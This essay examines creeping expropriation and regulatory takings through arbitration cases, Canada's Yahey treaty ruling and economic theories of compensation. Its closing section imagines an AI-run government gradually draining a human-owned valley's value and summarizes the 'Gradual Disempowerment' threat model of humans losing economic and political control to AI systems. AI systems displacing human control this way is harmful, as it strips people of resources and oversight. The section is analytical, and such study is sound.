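International law calls the taking of property expropriation. Many countries have signed investment treaties that promise compensation if they expropriate the property of each other's investors. A foreign company can usually bring its claim to a panel of arbitrators instead of the local courts. The treaties typically cover measures equivalent to expropriation as well as outright seizure. Tribunals can therefore apply them to creeping expropriation, in which a series of measures together takes an investment though no single measure does.

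In *CMS Gas Transmission Company v. The Argentine Republic* (2005), extracted by Trans-Lex, the arbitrators agreed with an earlier tribunal that creeping expropriation "is not clearly defined". They accepted that Argentina's measures had seriously affected the company's business, but found no expropriation because the investor still owned and controlled its investment. Most tribunals similarly require the investor to have lost nearly all the investment's value, use or control. Adding measures together therefore allows each one to be smaller, but their combined effect must still be very large.

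The general rule on a series of acts comes from the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Article 15 covers a composite act, which is a series of actions or omissions that is wrongful when taken as a whole. The breach occurs when a state takes the step that, together with the others, is enough to make the whole wrongful, even if more steps follow. The breach is then treated as having begun with the first step.

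Suppose a country raises a foreign-owned mine's royalties in January, restricts its exports in May and cancels its water licence in September. If the mine becomes unworkable only after the cancellation, the expropriation occurs in September, but a tribunal can then treat the breach as having begun in January. If the country had stopped in May, the owner would have suffered losses but no expropriation.

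Article 15 makes an accumulation of losses wrongful only if the obligation is one that a series of acts can breach, as the ban on genocide is. The commission's commentary also draws on a European human rights judgment in which the court looked for incidents numerous and connected enough to form a pattern. A state could therefore argue that measures adopted by different bodies for unrelated reasons are separate events, even if they hurt the same investor.

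### Siemens, Generation Ukraine and Hydro

The best-known account of a gradual taking comes from *Siemens v. Argentina* (2007). The German company Siemens won a contract in 1998 to produce Argentina's national identity cards and computerise its immigration controls. After a change of government, Argentina suspended parts of the system and demanded new terms. It ended the contract by Decree 669/01 on May 18, 2001.

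Argentina argued that each measure in a creeping expropriation must itself have an adverse effect, and that there was no such series because a successful renegotiation would have saved the contract. The tribunal agreed that each step must do some harm, but held that the harm need not be significant or illegal on its own. In the award, published by ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, the tribunal compared the final step to "the straw that breaks the camel's back". It rejected the renegotiation argument because the talks had failed and Argentina had never revoked the earlier measures. Siemens also did not have to prove that Argentina had intended to expropriate from the start, because the treaty referred to a measure's effects.

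The case is weaker authority for adding small steps together than that passage suggests, because the tribunal also found that the decree was an expropriation by itself. Siemens would have won even without the earlier measures. Those measures mattered more to the tribunal's judgment of Argentina's motives. Argentina defended the decree as a response to a fiscal crisis. The tribunal accepted that an emergency could justify such a law, but it thought Argentina had used the decree to continue something it had begun more than a year earlier, well before the crisis. A court that looked only at the latest rule would miss this kind of evidence.

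The tribunal in *Generation Ukraine v. Ukraine* (2003) held that a claim of creeping expropriation must also identify an investment that existed at a particular time and show how later acts reduced the investor's rights to it. An American company had complained that officials in Kyiv obstructed its plan for an office building over several years, partly by failing to provide proper land leases. The company had been acquiring its rights during the same years in which it said the city was taking them. The tribunal thought such a claim was possible in principle but would need much more precise evidence. It found that the city's conduct had not come close to creating a lasting obstacle, and the company lost.

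This baseline is a starting point for measuring the whole loss, unlike the date of purchase in American law. But an investor cannot claim for restrictions that were already in force when they invested.

*Hydro v. Albania* (2019) is a clearer example of measures with a combined effect. Italian investors had set up a television station in Albania. The case takes its name from a company connected with their hydroelectric project. In 2015 the authorities seized shares, froze bank accounts and sought the arrest of people behind the business. No law had closed the station or transferred it to the state, but a broadcaster cannot operate for long without access to its money. The tribunal found that the combined measures had expropriated the investment and awarded about €99 million. Albania's attempt to annul the award failed in 2021.

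All the measures in *Hydro* came within a short time and affected the same people. Zoning changes spread over 40 years and applied to a whole county would be much harder to present as a single act, although an owner might lose just as much.

### Keeping earlier steps from reducing the award

A tribunal that finds a creeping expropriation has to value property the state has already damaged. Suppose a company is worth $100 million when the measures begin. A tax reduces its value to $70 million, an export restriction reduces it to $40 million, and the state then cancels the company's licence. If the tribunal awards the value on the day before the cancellation, the company gets $40 million and the state pays nothing for the $60 million loss caused by the first two measures. The owner of the lot with twelve restrictions faced the same problem.

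Some treaties deal with this directly. The North American Free Trade Agreement, for instance, required tribunals to ignore any change in value that occurred because people had learned of an intended expropriation. The lawyers Michael Reisman and Robert Sloane proposed a more general solution in 2003. A tribunal can use one date for deciding when the expropriation happened and an earlier one for valuing the property. Or it can value the company at the later date as if none of the measures had been taken. The first method is simpler, but the second is fairer if the market has changed for other reasons, since an investor should not be compensated for, say, a fall in the price of copper.

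The *Siemens* tribunal dated the expropriation to the decree of May 18, 2001, but it did not limit the award to the company's market value on the previous day. Because the expropriation was unlawful, the tribunal followed a 1928 judgment that compensation should, as far as possible, wipe out all the consequences of an illegal act. It held that Siemens was entitled to the investment's value at the time of the award, or at the time of the expropriation if that was higher. In practice, it started from what Siemens had spent on the project, which Argentina's earlier measures could not reduce even if they made the business less attractive to a buyer.

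Siemens claimed a book value of $283.9 million, which included interest that its local subsidiary had paid to other Siemens companies at up to 14 percent. The tribunal allowed interest only at the group's own borrowing cost, about 2.35 percent. It also ordered payment in dollars, because the peso had been worth a dollar on the date of the expropriation and later lost much of its value. The total came to about $218 million. The tribunal refused a further $124.5 million for lost profits, as IISD's *Siemens v. Argentina* records.

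Argentina never paid the award, and in 2008 it asked for a revision after a Siemens executive told German courts that the company had won the contract through bribery. That December, Siemens and its Argentine subsidiary pleaded guilty to violating US foreign corruption law, and in 2009 Siemens gave up the award. The reasoning about composite acts survived, although the investment may never have deserved protection.

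### Deterring legitimate regulation

Critics argue that investment claims discourage governments from regulating. New Zealand, for example, delayed plain packaging for cigarettes while it waited for the outcome of tobacco companies' challenges to Australia's law. Such cases are hard to count, because a government that drops a plan early seldom explains why. The concern is greater when tribunals add measures together. An environment ministry may not know what the tax office did last year or what the mining agency will do next, so it cannot easily tell whether tightening a pollution limit will complete an expropriation, and it may decide to leave the limit alone.

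The usual reply is that international law has its own version of the police power. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005) and *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), tribunals held that a state does not expropriate property when it regulates in good faith, for a public purpose and without discrimination. Philip Morris had challenged two rules, one requiring large health warnings and the other limiting each brand to a single version. On this view, a series of genuine health rules is lawful however much the rules cost together. The doctrine of creeping expropriation then applies mainly to governments that put pressure on a particular investor, as Albania did.

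That reply protects regulators, but it also removes much of the appeal of adding measures together. An investor ruined by ten general laws passed in good faith gets no compensation, just like an owner in the United States. To decide a case, a tribunal has to judge whether the state acted in good faith, and the series of laws may itself be the best evidence that it did not.

Disputes over gold mining in Colombia show how tribunals have recently applied the police power. Colombia restricted mining in its páramos, high wetlands that supply water to its cities, and spent years drawing and redrawing the protected area at Santurbán. The Canadian company Eco Oro claimed nearly $700 million. In 2021 a majority of the tribunal held that the ban was a legitimate use of the police power and therefore not an expropriation, but that Colombia had breached a separate duty of fair treatment by handling the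 boundary erratically. In July 2024 the tribunal awarded Eco Oro nothing because the company had not proved what the breach had cost it. Another tribunal had dismissed a similar claim by Red Eagle that February.

These results should reassure regulators about expropriation claims, but not about claims of unfair treatment, which do not require a near-total loss. CMS failed to prove an expropriation and still won $133 million from Argentina for unfair treatment. Even a state that wins may spend years and millions of dollars on its defence. Results on expropriation can also vary. In 2022 a tribunal ordered Italy to pay the oil company Rockhopper about €190 million because Italy had refused it a concession after banning drilling near the coast. A committee annulled the award in June 2025 on a ground concerning one of the arbitrators, which left the legal effect of the ban unsettled.

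### A treaty right worn away

A Canadian court has applied similar reasoning to harm from projects that the government permitted. Treaty 8, signed in 1899, covers about 840,000 square kilometres of western and northern Canada. In it, the government promised Indigenous peoples that they could keep hunting, trapping and fishing there, except on land it might take up "from time to time" for settlement, mining, lumbering and other purposes. Its negotiators also assured them that they would be as free to hunt and fish after the treaty as if they had never signed it. The ancestors of the Blueberry River First Nations, in northeastern British Columbia, joined the treaty in 1900.

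Over the following century the Province approved oil and gas wells, logging, roads, dams and farms across Blueberry's territory. In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), Justice Emily Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia found that their combined effects had breached the treaty. According to Hamilton and Ettinger's *Yahey v British Columbia and the Clarification of the Standard* (2021), this was the first time a court had found a treaty infringement based on the cumulative effects of many projects.

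The Province argued that it infringed the treaty only if it took up so much land that Blueberry had no meaningful right to hunt, fish or trap left, a threshold close to the one in *Lucas*. Burke thought the Province's threshold would make Blueberry wait until the right was gone, when a court could no longer do much to help. She asked instead whether the right had been significantly or meaningfully diminished.

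Burke also had to decide what total area to compare the affected land with. In an earlier dispute over a winter road that would take up 23 square kilometres, Alberta had argued from the size of the whole Treaty 8 area, of which the road would cover less than 0.003 percent. Canada's Supreme Court rejected that comparison in 2005 because it made no sense to tell hunters who had lost their own grounds to use those of another people hundreds of kilometres away. Courts therefore look at the territory that a particular First Nation has traditionally used.

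The most striking evidence came from maps. Blueberry's claim area covers about 4 million hectares, slightly less than Switzerland. By 2018, 85 percent of it lay within 250 metres of a disturbance such as a road, well or clearing, and 91 percent lay within 500 metres. In data from January 2016, the figures were 73 and 84 percent. Part of the increase came from new development, and part from counting trails, recreation sites and communities, which the earlier data had left out.

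These percentages count land near a disturbance as well as the disturbed land itself. The map adds 250 metres to each side of a road, so a road ten metres wide becomes a strip 510 metres wide, and a fairly thin network of roads can cover most of a region. The Province made this objection, and added that people can still hunt in a logged forest. Burke answered that the figures came from the Province's own records, which its officials had helped compile and called the best available. She also had other supporting evidence. Federal scientists had concluded that at least 65 percent of a caribou herd's range must be undisturbed for the herd to have a 60 percent chance of sustaining itself. Government reports put the disturbed share of one herd's range within Blueberry's territory at 79 to 93 percent. Members of the First Nations described how much harder it had become to find animals and places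 to hunt.

The Province had relied on its duty to consult First Nations before approving each project. Burke found that this did not solve the problem, because officials considering one well or one cutting permit had no effective way to account for all the others. Blueberry had been raising the issue for at least a decade. In 2020, an Alberta judge had called the promise in Treaty 8 "easy to fulfill initially but difficult to keep as time goes on". Successive permits can together break such a promise even if no single permit does.

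Burke declared that the Province had breached the treaty and that it could not keep authorising activities that unjustifiably infringed Blueberry's rights. She suspended the second declaration for six months so that the two sides could negotiate, and ordered them to work out enforceable ways of managing cumulative effects. She did not award money for the lost hunting. The Province did not appeal.

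### The settlement and later claims

An interim agreement in 2021 allowed 195 approved projects to go ahead, held back 20 others and created a $35 million fund to restore land, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Initial agreement between Blueberry River First Nations and the Province of BC*. The full settlement, reached in January 2023, included a $200 million restoration fund and new protected areas, according to Fasken's *BC agreement with Blueberry River and other Nations reopen land to development* (2023). Bennett Jones' *Blueberry River First Nation Treaty 8 First Nations and Province of BC* reported that Blueberry also received a financial package of $87.5 million.

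The settlement limits total disturbance as well as individual projects. The Government of British Columbia's *Watch the Province and Blueberry River First Nations reach an agreement* reports a cap of 750 hectares on new disturbance from oil and gas while the parties prepare more detailed plans. The settlement also aims to halve such disturbance compared with the years before the judgment, and it cuts logging in the area by about 350,000 cubic metres a year. The cap lets officials see how much more disturbance is allowed before they approve the next well. Under takings law, a town has no comparable running total of the restrictions on a piece of land.

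Blueberry's loss differed in kind from that of an owner whose town forbids building. Its members did not own most of the land where they hunted, and they complained mainly about what the Province had let other people do there. The right belonged to a people, had constitutional protection and could not be sold, so a fall in market value would have measured the harm poorly. Burke could order the Province to leave enough land for hunting to continue, whereas a landowner who proves a taking usually gets a payment and loses the use for good. Where the settlement restricted some businesses' own use of the forest, the Province took the more familiar approach of promising to compensate the logging companies.

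The settlement has also caused disputes within Blueberry. Two elders, Clarence and Joe Apsassin, challenged how its council had made decisions about the agreement and how it had removed a former chief. In November 2025 a federal judge partly agreed with them, holding that the council should have consulted members before making such large decisions, according to Energeticcity.ca's *Judge partly grants judicial review, rules BRFN council violated bylaws* (2025). When a right belongs to a whole community, somebody has to decide how much of it to trade for money or jobs, a problem that a single landowner does not have.

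Other First Nations have filed similar claims in Alberta, Saskatchewan and Ontario, according to Duncanson, Sutherland and colleagues in *The Regulation and Litigation of Cumulative Effects on Indigenous Rights*. The Beaver Lake Cree Nation filed one in 2008, and the governments of Alberta and Canada argued that the court should consider only approvals granted before the lawsuit. A judge disagreed in August 2024, so the claim now covers government actions up to the trial, which the Alberta Wilderness Association (2024) expected in 2026. With a 2008 cut-off, the governments could have kept approving projects for many years without adding to the total before the court.

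In 2025 Alberta's Court of Appeal let the Mikisew Cree and other First Nations challenge the province's whole system of consultation. Mondaq's *Alberta Court of Appeal confirms that systemic challenge to provincial consultation regime* explains that Alberta had wanted them to dispute consultation project by project. The case can now go to trial, but the court did not decide whether the system is unlawful.

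## Why compensate, and for which losses

Laws differ on when small losses add up to a claim, partly because people disagree about why a government should pay owners at all. Under some theories, compensation should maximize the total benefit to society, while others start from what owners have a right to. Most theorists had a single severe rule in mind, and few dealt directly with a long series of mild ones.

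### Michelman's three costs

The law professor who gave the denominator its name also wrote the best-known account of when to compensate. Michelman (1967), in *Property, Utility, and Fairness*, began with Jeremy Bentham's idea that property is a basis for expectations. People work and invest because they trust the rules to let them keep much of what they produce. A government that upsets this trust may discourage them, but one that had to pay for every disappointment could do very little. Michelman therefore compared three quantities:

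- Efficiency gains are what the winners would pay to have a measure adopted, minus what the losers would demand for agreeing to it.
- Demoralization costs are the distress of losers and their sympathisers when they learn that nobody will compensate them, plus the production society loses because they and other worried observers work or invest less.
- Settlement costs are the time, effort and resources needed to compensate the losers and everyone else with a similar claim. The payments themselves do not count, because they only move money between people.

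A government that goes ahead with a measure bears settlement costs if it compensates owners and demoralization costs if it doesn't, so it should compensate them when demoralization costs exceed settlement costs. If both exceed the efficiency gains, it should drop the measure.

Suppose a town of 100 landowners adopts a rule that is worth $2,000 to each of them but also costs ten of them $10,000 each. The benefits total $200,000 and the losses $100,000, so the efficiency gain is $100,000. Compensating the ten would take $60,000 in appraisals, lawyers and hearings, while refusing would cause only $10,000 of demoralization, so the town should not pay.

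If one family bore the whole $100,000 loss, outrage on its behalf might raise the demoralization costs to $90,000, and settling a single claim might cost only $20,000. The town should then compensate the family. But if the rule were worth only $1,100 to each owner, the efficiency gains would be $10,000, less than either cost, and the town should abandon the rule.

Now suppose the town adopts ten rules like the original one, and the same ten owners lose every time. A court that considers each rule alone will always compare $10,000 of demoralization with $60,000 of settlement costs and refuse payment. But demoralization may grow faster than the number of rules. Michelman thought people could live with accidents, which they can insure against, but would stay on edge if a majority seemed to be exploiting them deliberately. Ten rules against the same people look much more deliberate than one.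 If total demoralization after n rules is $10,000 × n², the town's choices are:

| Policy | Cost over ten rules | Efficiency gains left |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay | $1,000,000 of demoralization | $0 |
| Pay after every rule | $600,000 of settlement costs | $400,000 |
| Promise one payment for the combined loss | $100,000 of settlement costs | $900,000 |

The last row assumes that one large settlement costs $100,000 and that owners trust the promise. On these figures, paying for the first rule alone would cost $50,000 more than it saved, but never paying for the series would cancel the town's entire gain. A council that counted the demoralization added by each new rule would start paying at the fourth, which adds $70,000, while a court that treated every rule as the first would never require payment.

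The result depends on demoralization growing this way, and Michelman gave a reason why it might not. He suggested that courts focus on severe losses because they assume that people see themselves as owning particular things and that losing one hurts more than an equal fall in overall wealth. An owner who loses a little from each rule may never feel that they have lost a particular thing. But Michelman thought the assumption about pain was the most doubtful part of the courts' reasoning. Demoralization is also likely to grow slowly if different owners lose each time, or if the losers have enough political influence to get something in return.

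### Michelman's fairness test

Michelman also proposed a test of fairness that does not depend on how much society produces. He adapted it from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would accept if they might end up in the worst position those principles allowed. Under this test, refusing to pay is fair if the disappointed owner ought to be able to see that, in the long run, consistently refusing such claims is less risky for people like them than consistently paying. A town that pays too readily may have to give up worthwhile projects because of the settlement costs, but if it pays too rarely, someone may bear a loss so heavy that they miss out on the general gains.

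If the ten rules burden a different ten owners each time, every owner loses $10,000 once and gains $2,000 ten times, ending up $10,000 ahead. If the town reimbursed the losers after every rule, each owner would pay $16,000 in taxes for compensation and settlement costs and end up only $4,000 ahead. An owner who loses this year therefore has a good reason to accept a practice of not paying. But if the same ten owners lose every time, each of them loses $100,000 and gains $20,000, so even in the long run they have no reason to accept the practice.

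The two tests usually lead to the same result, but Michelman gave an example where they might not. Conservation officials stop people from crossing a wilderness by air and later by land, so the owner of a small hunting and fishing camp has to close it. The fairness test requires payment. An administrator interested only in total welfare might refuse to pay because he expects few people to hear about the case and be demoralized by it. Small restrictions often attract little attention, so the fairness test protects their victims better.

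Michelman doubted that courts could apply either test well and thought legislatures and agencies had neglected their part in deciding when to compensate. Legislatures and agencies can keep track of a series of rules better than a court, which considers only the claim before it. But a legislature that compensates owners for the series must persuade the majority that benefited from the rules to pay.

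### Why full payment can lead owners to overbuild

Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) showed in *The Taking of Land* that compensating owners can make them build too much. Most legal writers had assumed that compensation was at least harmless to the economy.

Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the government will demolish a house to build a road. Adding another storey costs $100,000 and raises the house's value by $120,000. Since the storey has only a 75 percent chance of surviving, its expected value to society is $90,000, less than it costs. An owner who expects compensation at full market value will still build it, because he gets the extra $120,000 whether or not the road comes, while an owner who expects no compensation will not.

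More generally, let V(x) be the value of the property after the owner has invested x dollars, V′(x) the value added by the last dollar, and p the chance of a taking. The efficient investment satisfies:

(1 − p)V′(x) = 1

A fully compensated owner ignores p and invests more, continuing until V′(x) = 1. Miceli and Segerson (2011) explain in *Regulatory Takings* that the same model covers a ban on using the property. They also point out that any payment fixed in advance works as well as no payment, because it does not rise when the owner builds more. The argument therefore applies only to compensation that grows with the owner's investment.

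The result also assumes that the owner's building does not affect the government's decision. If it does, an owner who expects no payment may overbuild to make the land too valuable to take. Blume and colleagues found that neither full payment nor zero payment is generally efficient in that case. Shapiro, one of those colleagues, later wrote in *Taking the Castle* (2002) that paying nothing for seized land would be grossly unfair and that no democracy would accept it.

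When the government restricts property in stages, each rule may make the next more likely. If it pays the current market value each time, owners have a growing incentive to put up buildings that the government will soon have to pay for. The government could prevent this by basing all payments on the property's value when the restrictions began, but owners would then get nothing for sensible improvements they had made since.

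### Legal change as a risk to insure

To an owner, losing $100,000 to a new law is much like losing it to a flood. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that governments should usually treat the two alike and let markets deal with both. If a government compensates flood victims, people build too much on flood plains. Private insurance can protect owners without encouraging them to overbuild, because the premium rises with the amount at risk. In the road example, an insurer would charge about $30,000 more to cover the extra storey. The owner would then gain only $90,000 from spending $100,000, and would not build. A large company with many shareholders hardly needs insurance, since each shareholder bears little of the risk.

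Kaplow's *Transition Policy* (2003) adds that changes in the law produce gains as well as losses, and that the reasons for offsetting one usually apply to the other. By the same logic, a government that paid owners whenever a rule hurt them would also tax them whenever a rule helped them.

On this view, a single small restriction gives little reason to compensate owners, and a predictable series of them gives even less. Owners who can see the rules tightening should invest less in whatever the next rule is likely to forbid, and promising to compensate them would remove their reason to do so.

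Owners can buy flood insurance but can rarely insure against a new law. A zoning change affects every insured owner in a district at once, so an insurer could face all the claims together. Kaplow's *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action* shows that government relief is inefficient even when private insurance works imperfectly, but imperfect insurance is still better than none. Shavell's *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change* (2014) concludes that, because insurance is lacking, the law should change less sharply than would otherwise be best. That is partly an argument for restricting land use in small steps, as long as the steps give people time to adjust and together go no further than a single rule would have.

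*Uncompensated Takings*, a reply in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that replacing compensation with private insurance would bring negligible gains at best. It treats compensation as part of what makes a forced transfer of property legitimate, but does not conclude that governments must pay for every burden they impose.

Kaplow's main argument also assumes that the new rules are good ones. If people expect the government to seize dangerous equipment, they will buy less of it, which is a benefit, but if they expect it to seize all capital, they will produce less of everything. Kaplow accepts this distinction, and also accepts that the danger of abuse is greater when a government singles out an individual or small group. A series of rules could have either effect. Gradually tighter limits on draining fields may discourage drainage that would flood a town. But if the rules are gradually transferring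 the value of land to the neighbours, the expectation of more rules will discourage useful investment long before the last rule is made.

### Who loses when buyers expect a restriction

Michelman argued that someone who buys land under threat of a restriction has no good claim to compensation when it is imposed, because the price already reflected the risk. If a lot is worth $1 million without the restriction and $600,000 with it, buyers who see a 25 percent chance of the restriction and expect no compensation will pay $900,000. A California court used this reasoning in *H.F.H. Ltd. v. Superior Court* (1975) when it refused to compensate the owner of commercial land that had been rezoned for housing.

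But whoever owned the lot when the threat became known has still lost $100,000. Epstein pointed this out, as did Fischel and Shapiro. Miceli and Segerson show that promising the buyer full compensation would protect the earlier owner too, because the lot would then sell for the full $1 million. When restrictions come in a series, each new threat can impose such a loss on whoever owns the land at the time. Some of these owners will have sold before the rule takes effect, and the law offers them no claim.

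Often nobody can tell how much of the risk a buyer anticipated. A developer named Haas paid about $1.6 million to complete a site in San Francisco after the city approved an apartment building there. Neighbours protested, the city imposed a height limit that greatly reduced the land's value, and a court refused compensation. Shapiro sympathises with Haas but notes that nobody knows whether the land would have cost more, perhaps $2 million, if the city had guaranteed not to change the rules.

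### Whether free rules lead to too many rules

Many economists have argued that governments must compensate owners because they would otherwise regulate too much. If a rule brings $100,000 in benefits and costs owners $150,000, a council that looks only at its own budget may adopt it if it doesn't have to compensate them, but not if it does. Economists call this fiscal illusion. If it is real, a series of rules without compensation is especially worrying, because the council never has to consider their total cost to owners.

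Fischel's version of the argument is about votes more than budgets. A majority of local voters can benefit from restricting land that belongs to a few others, who can neither outvote them nor move the land elsewhere. Shapiro describes a model that he and Fischel built, in which people choose a compensation rule before knowing whose land the government will take. In that model, paying nothing is efficient only if officials care solely about efficiency or landowners cannot influence them, and most governments fit neither description.

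There are good reasons to doubt the simple budget argument. Kaplow observes that officials don't receive a rule's benefits either, so making them pay for its costs could leave them too cautious. A few owners with large losses may also lobby harder than thousands of people with small gains, and paying those owners may buy off their opposition and allow more regulation. *Economic Implications of Takings*, in the *Vermont Law Review*, finds that regulation has tended to expand in American farm policy, where compensation is normal, and that people misrepresent what they had expected in order to collect it. But Kaplow also cites a study in which federal highway money tended to shift towards states with weaker compensation requirements, which suggests that having to pay holds back at least some projects.

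The lobbying objection is weaker for gradual restrictions. Ten owners facing losses of $100,000 each would probably hire a lawyer and go to the council meeting. If each owner instead faces ten separate losses of $10,000, none may seem worth the trouble. Sidak's *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power* describes an economic theory in which governments supply regulation to interest groups in exchange for votes, contributions or public praise. Politicians in such a system would have good reason to prefer restrictions too small to provoke opposition.

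Fischel proposed that a town should be able to stop owners from behaving worse than the community's normal standard without paying them, but should pay when it demands more than that standard. A suburb could therefore ban a pig farm without paying but would have to pay an owner to keep a house lot as open space. This works well for one unusual demand, but over a long series of demands the standard may change, because once everyone obeys a rule, obeying it becomes normal. Fischel's approach would then need a fixed date for judging what was normal, much as takings law needs a baseline.

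Miceli and Segerson proposed that a government should pay in full for an inefficient restriction and nothing for an efficient one. If a ban costs an owner $400,000 and is worth $500,000 to others, the owner gets nothing. If it is worth only $300,000 to others, the government would owe the owner $400,000, so it should drop the ban. In theory, this rule gives both owners and the government good incentives, though courts would need to measure the benefits accurately. The rule also treats a series of restrictions consistently, because if each one brings more benefit than it costs, the whole series does too, but an owner ruined by ten such restrictions would receive nothing.

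### Building early to escape the next rule

If governments don't compensate owners for restrictions, this can also lead owners to build too soon. Dana (1995) named this problem in *Natural Preservation and the Race to Develop*, and the Cato Institute later raised it in the Bamboo Key case. Miceli and Segerson give a simple model of it.

Consider a woodland that is worth $300,000 if the owner develops it now and $400,000, in today's money, if the owner waits for a better market. There is a 50 percent chance that the government will ban development first, which would leave the land worth $100,000 to the owner but protect habitat worth $200,000 to the public. The two sides value waiting differently:

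- for the owner: 0.5 × $100,000 + 0.5 × $400,000 = $250,000
- for society: 0.5 × ($100,000 + $200,000) + 0.5 × $400,000 = $350,000

Society would gain from waiting, but the owner does better by clearing the trees now. A promise to pay the owner slightly more than $100,000 if a ban is imposed would be enough to change the owner's mind, even though the ban would cost the owner $300,000. Without any promise, this owner builds early once the chance of a ban exceeds one in three. Each new restriction on nearby land may raise the owner's estimate of that chance toward the threshold.

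There is some evidence that owners act early to avoid restrictions on their land. It is illegal to damage the habitat of the endangered red-cockaded woodpecker, which lives in old pines, but landowners can keep the birds away by never letting the trees grow old. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) found that North Carolina forest owners near woodpecker colonies were more likely to cut their timber early. A later paper by Lueck and Michael (2004) found the effect in data from the 1980s but little sign of it in the 1990s, so the effect is not inevitable.

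Full payment can therefore lead owners to build too much, and no payment can lead them to build too early. A payment that does not increase with the amount built would reduce both problems.

### Epstein on partial losses

In *Takings* (1985), Epstein asked what owners are entitled to, whatever the effect on total wealth. Hummel (1987), reviewing the book, placed it in an academic revival of classical liberalism, the belief in free markets and limited government. Epstein starts from the premise that a government is only an agent of its citizens and has no more rights against an owner than they have. If neighbours would have to pay to take away an owner's right to build, they must also pay when they take it by vote. The government can stop a nuisance without paying, however, because the neighbours could have stopped it in court.

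On this account every partial loss is a taking, but cash is not always necessary. The rule may already compensate owners through the benefits they get from restrictions on their neighbours, which is called reciprocity of advantage. If a zoning rule costs each owner $5,000 and gives each of them $7,000 in such benefits, everyone has already been compensated. If a town's rule costs ten owners $10,000 each and gives each of them only $2,000 in benefits, the town owes each of them $8,000.

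Epstein's approach is the simplest answer to gradual restriction. If the town settles every loss as it occurs, unpaid losses never accumulate, and nobody has to decide when the series began or when it went too far. But on the earlier figures, the town would spend $60,000 on each rule to deliver $80,000 in compensation. It would also have to measure benefits that are often vague, such as the value of a quieter street. Kaplow warns that a strict ban on all redistribution, even incidental, would make even limited government nearly impossible. Oregon's experience with Measure 37, under which any fall in value supported a claim, suggests his warning is realistic.

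A government could keep Epstein's principle and reduce the cost by recording small net losses and compensating owners for several at once. The scheme would be somewhat less simple than his, since owners would have to wait for payment and officials would have to keep accounts for every property.

### Sax and the duties of ownership

The law professor Joseph Sax offered two accounts that would require much less compensation. In 1964 he argued that a government should pay when it acquires property for its own enterprises, such as land for an airport, but not when it settles a conflict between private owners, such as by stopping a factory from sending smoke over nearby houses. In 1971 he went further and argued that a government owes nothing for regulating any use whose harmful effects spill over onto other people.

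The number of rules matters little under either account. If settling one conflict requires no payment, neither does settling twenty, even if the owner has almost nothing left. The 1964 account does allow a claim when a series of rules gradually gives the government something it wanted for itself. For example, an airport might limit nearby buildings to ten storeys, then five, then one, until it had all the open air it would otherwise have bought. Sax's 1971 account makes even that claim difficult, because tall buildings near a runway clearly affect other people.

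Miceli and Segerson report Fischel's objection that nearly every use of land affects someone else, so spillovers cannot determine which uses a government may restrict without compensation. Scalia found the same difficulty in *Lucas* with distinguishing between preventing harm and conferring a benefit. The difficulty is more serious in a long series of rules, because a legislature can find a new spillover to justify each one.

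On a related view, ownership carries obligations to the community, so a law that enforces them takes nothing. In *Just v. Marinette County* (1972), Wisconsin's highest court upheld a rule against filling a wetland, although filling it would not have been a nuisance. The court wrote that an owner has "no absolute and unlimited right" to change the essential character of his land for an unsuitable use that injures others. The public trust doctrine, an old rule that keeps navigable waters and shorelines for the public, rests on a similar idea.

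This view explains better than Epstein's why owners' rights can change as people learn more. Lawmakers once considered wetlands a nuisance and wanted owners to drain them, but people now value them for controlling floods and cleaning water. The view is less clear about how far owners' obligations can grow. Almost any undeveloped land has a natural character that building would change, so the Wisconsin court's reasoning could eventually support a ban on all new building. The view is most convincing when everyone in a similar position has the same duty. If the law keeps adding duties only for the owners of older apartment buildings, calling those duties obligations does not explain why these owners should carry so much of the burden.

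### What each theory would pay for

Few of these writers discussed a long series of restrictions, so the last two columns contain inferences from their reasoning rather than their own conclusions. "General rules" are rules whose burdens fall on different people over time, or that bring comparable benefits to the people they burden.

| Theory | One severe rule | Many small general rules | Many small rules aimed at one group |
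|---|---|---|---|
| Michelman, cost rule | Usually pay | Do not pay | Pay once demoralization exceeds settlement costs |
| Michelman, fairness test | Usually pay | Do not pay | Pay for the combined loss |
| Blume and colleagues | Nothing, or a sum fixed in advance | Same | Same |
| Kaplow | Rely on insurance unless power is abused | Rely on insurance | Stronger case for paying, because abuse is likelier |
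| Fischel | Pay if it demands more than normal conduct | Do not pay | Pay, judging normal conduct from a fixed date |
| Epstein | Pay unless it stops a nuisance | Pay only for losses the benefits do not cover | Pay at every step |
| Sax, 1964 | Pay if the government acquires the property for its own enterprise | Do not pay | Pay only if the series has that result |
| Sax, 1971 | Do not pay if the use has spillovers | Do not pay | Do not pay if the uses have spillovers |
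| Social obligation | Do not pay if the owner already had the duty | Do not pay | Depends on whether others in a similar position share the duty |

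## Whether humanity would be owed compensation for resources lost by degrees

Suppose people own a river valley worth $100 billion, where they live and farm. Over fifty years, a government run by or for AI systems adopts ten rules there. One rule bans irrigation because the water is worth more for cooling computers. Another bans new houses because they would use power that data centres need, and a later one bans heavy lorries because they shake a chip factory. Each rule costs the owners $8 billion and is worth $12 billion to AI-run firms. After the tenth rule, the owners still hold title to the whole valley, but it is worth only $20 billion, and the firms have gained $120 billion.

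The tenth rule removed the largest share of the valley's remaining value, but that was only 29 percent. An American court that judged the rules one at a time would probably find no taking. If the same thing happened in every valley, people could lose most of what they can now do with the Earth without anyone seizing any land.

### Losing resources without a seizure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Today these institutions need people. Workers receive about 60 percent of national income in the United States, and governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. If AI systems did this work better and more cheaply, companies and states that kept people in charge would lose ground to rivals that did not. Institutions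 would then have steadily less reason to serve human interests.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford even necessities. AI systems might also draft laws, interpret them and decide cases. A government that relied on these systems could easily adopt the valley's rules, because they would keep finding more efficient uses for the same water and power.

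*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while the economy still needed human work, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

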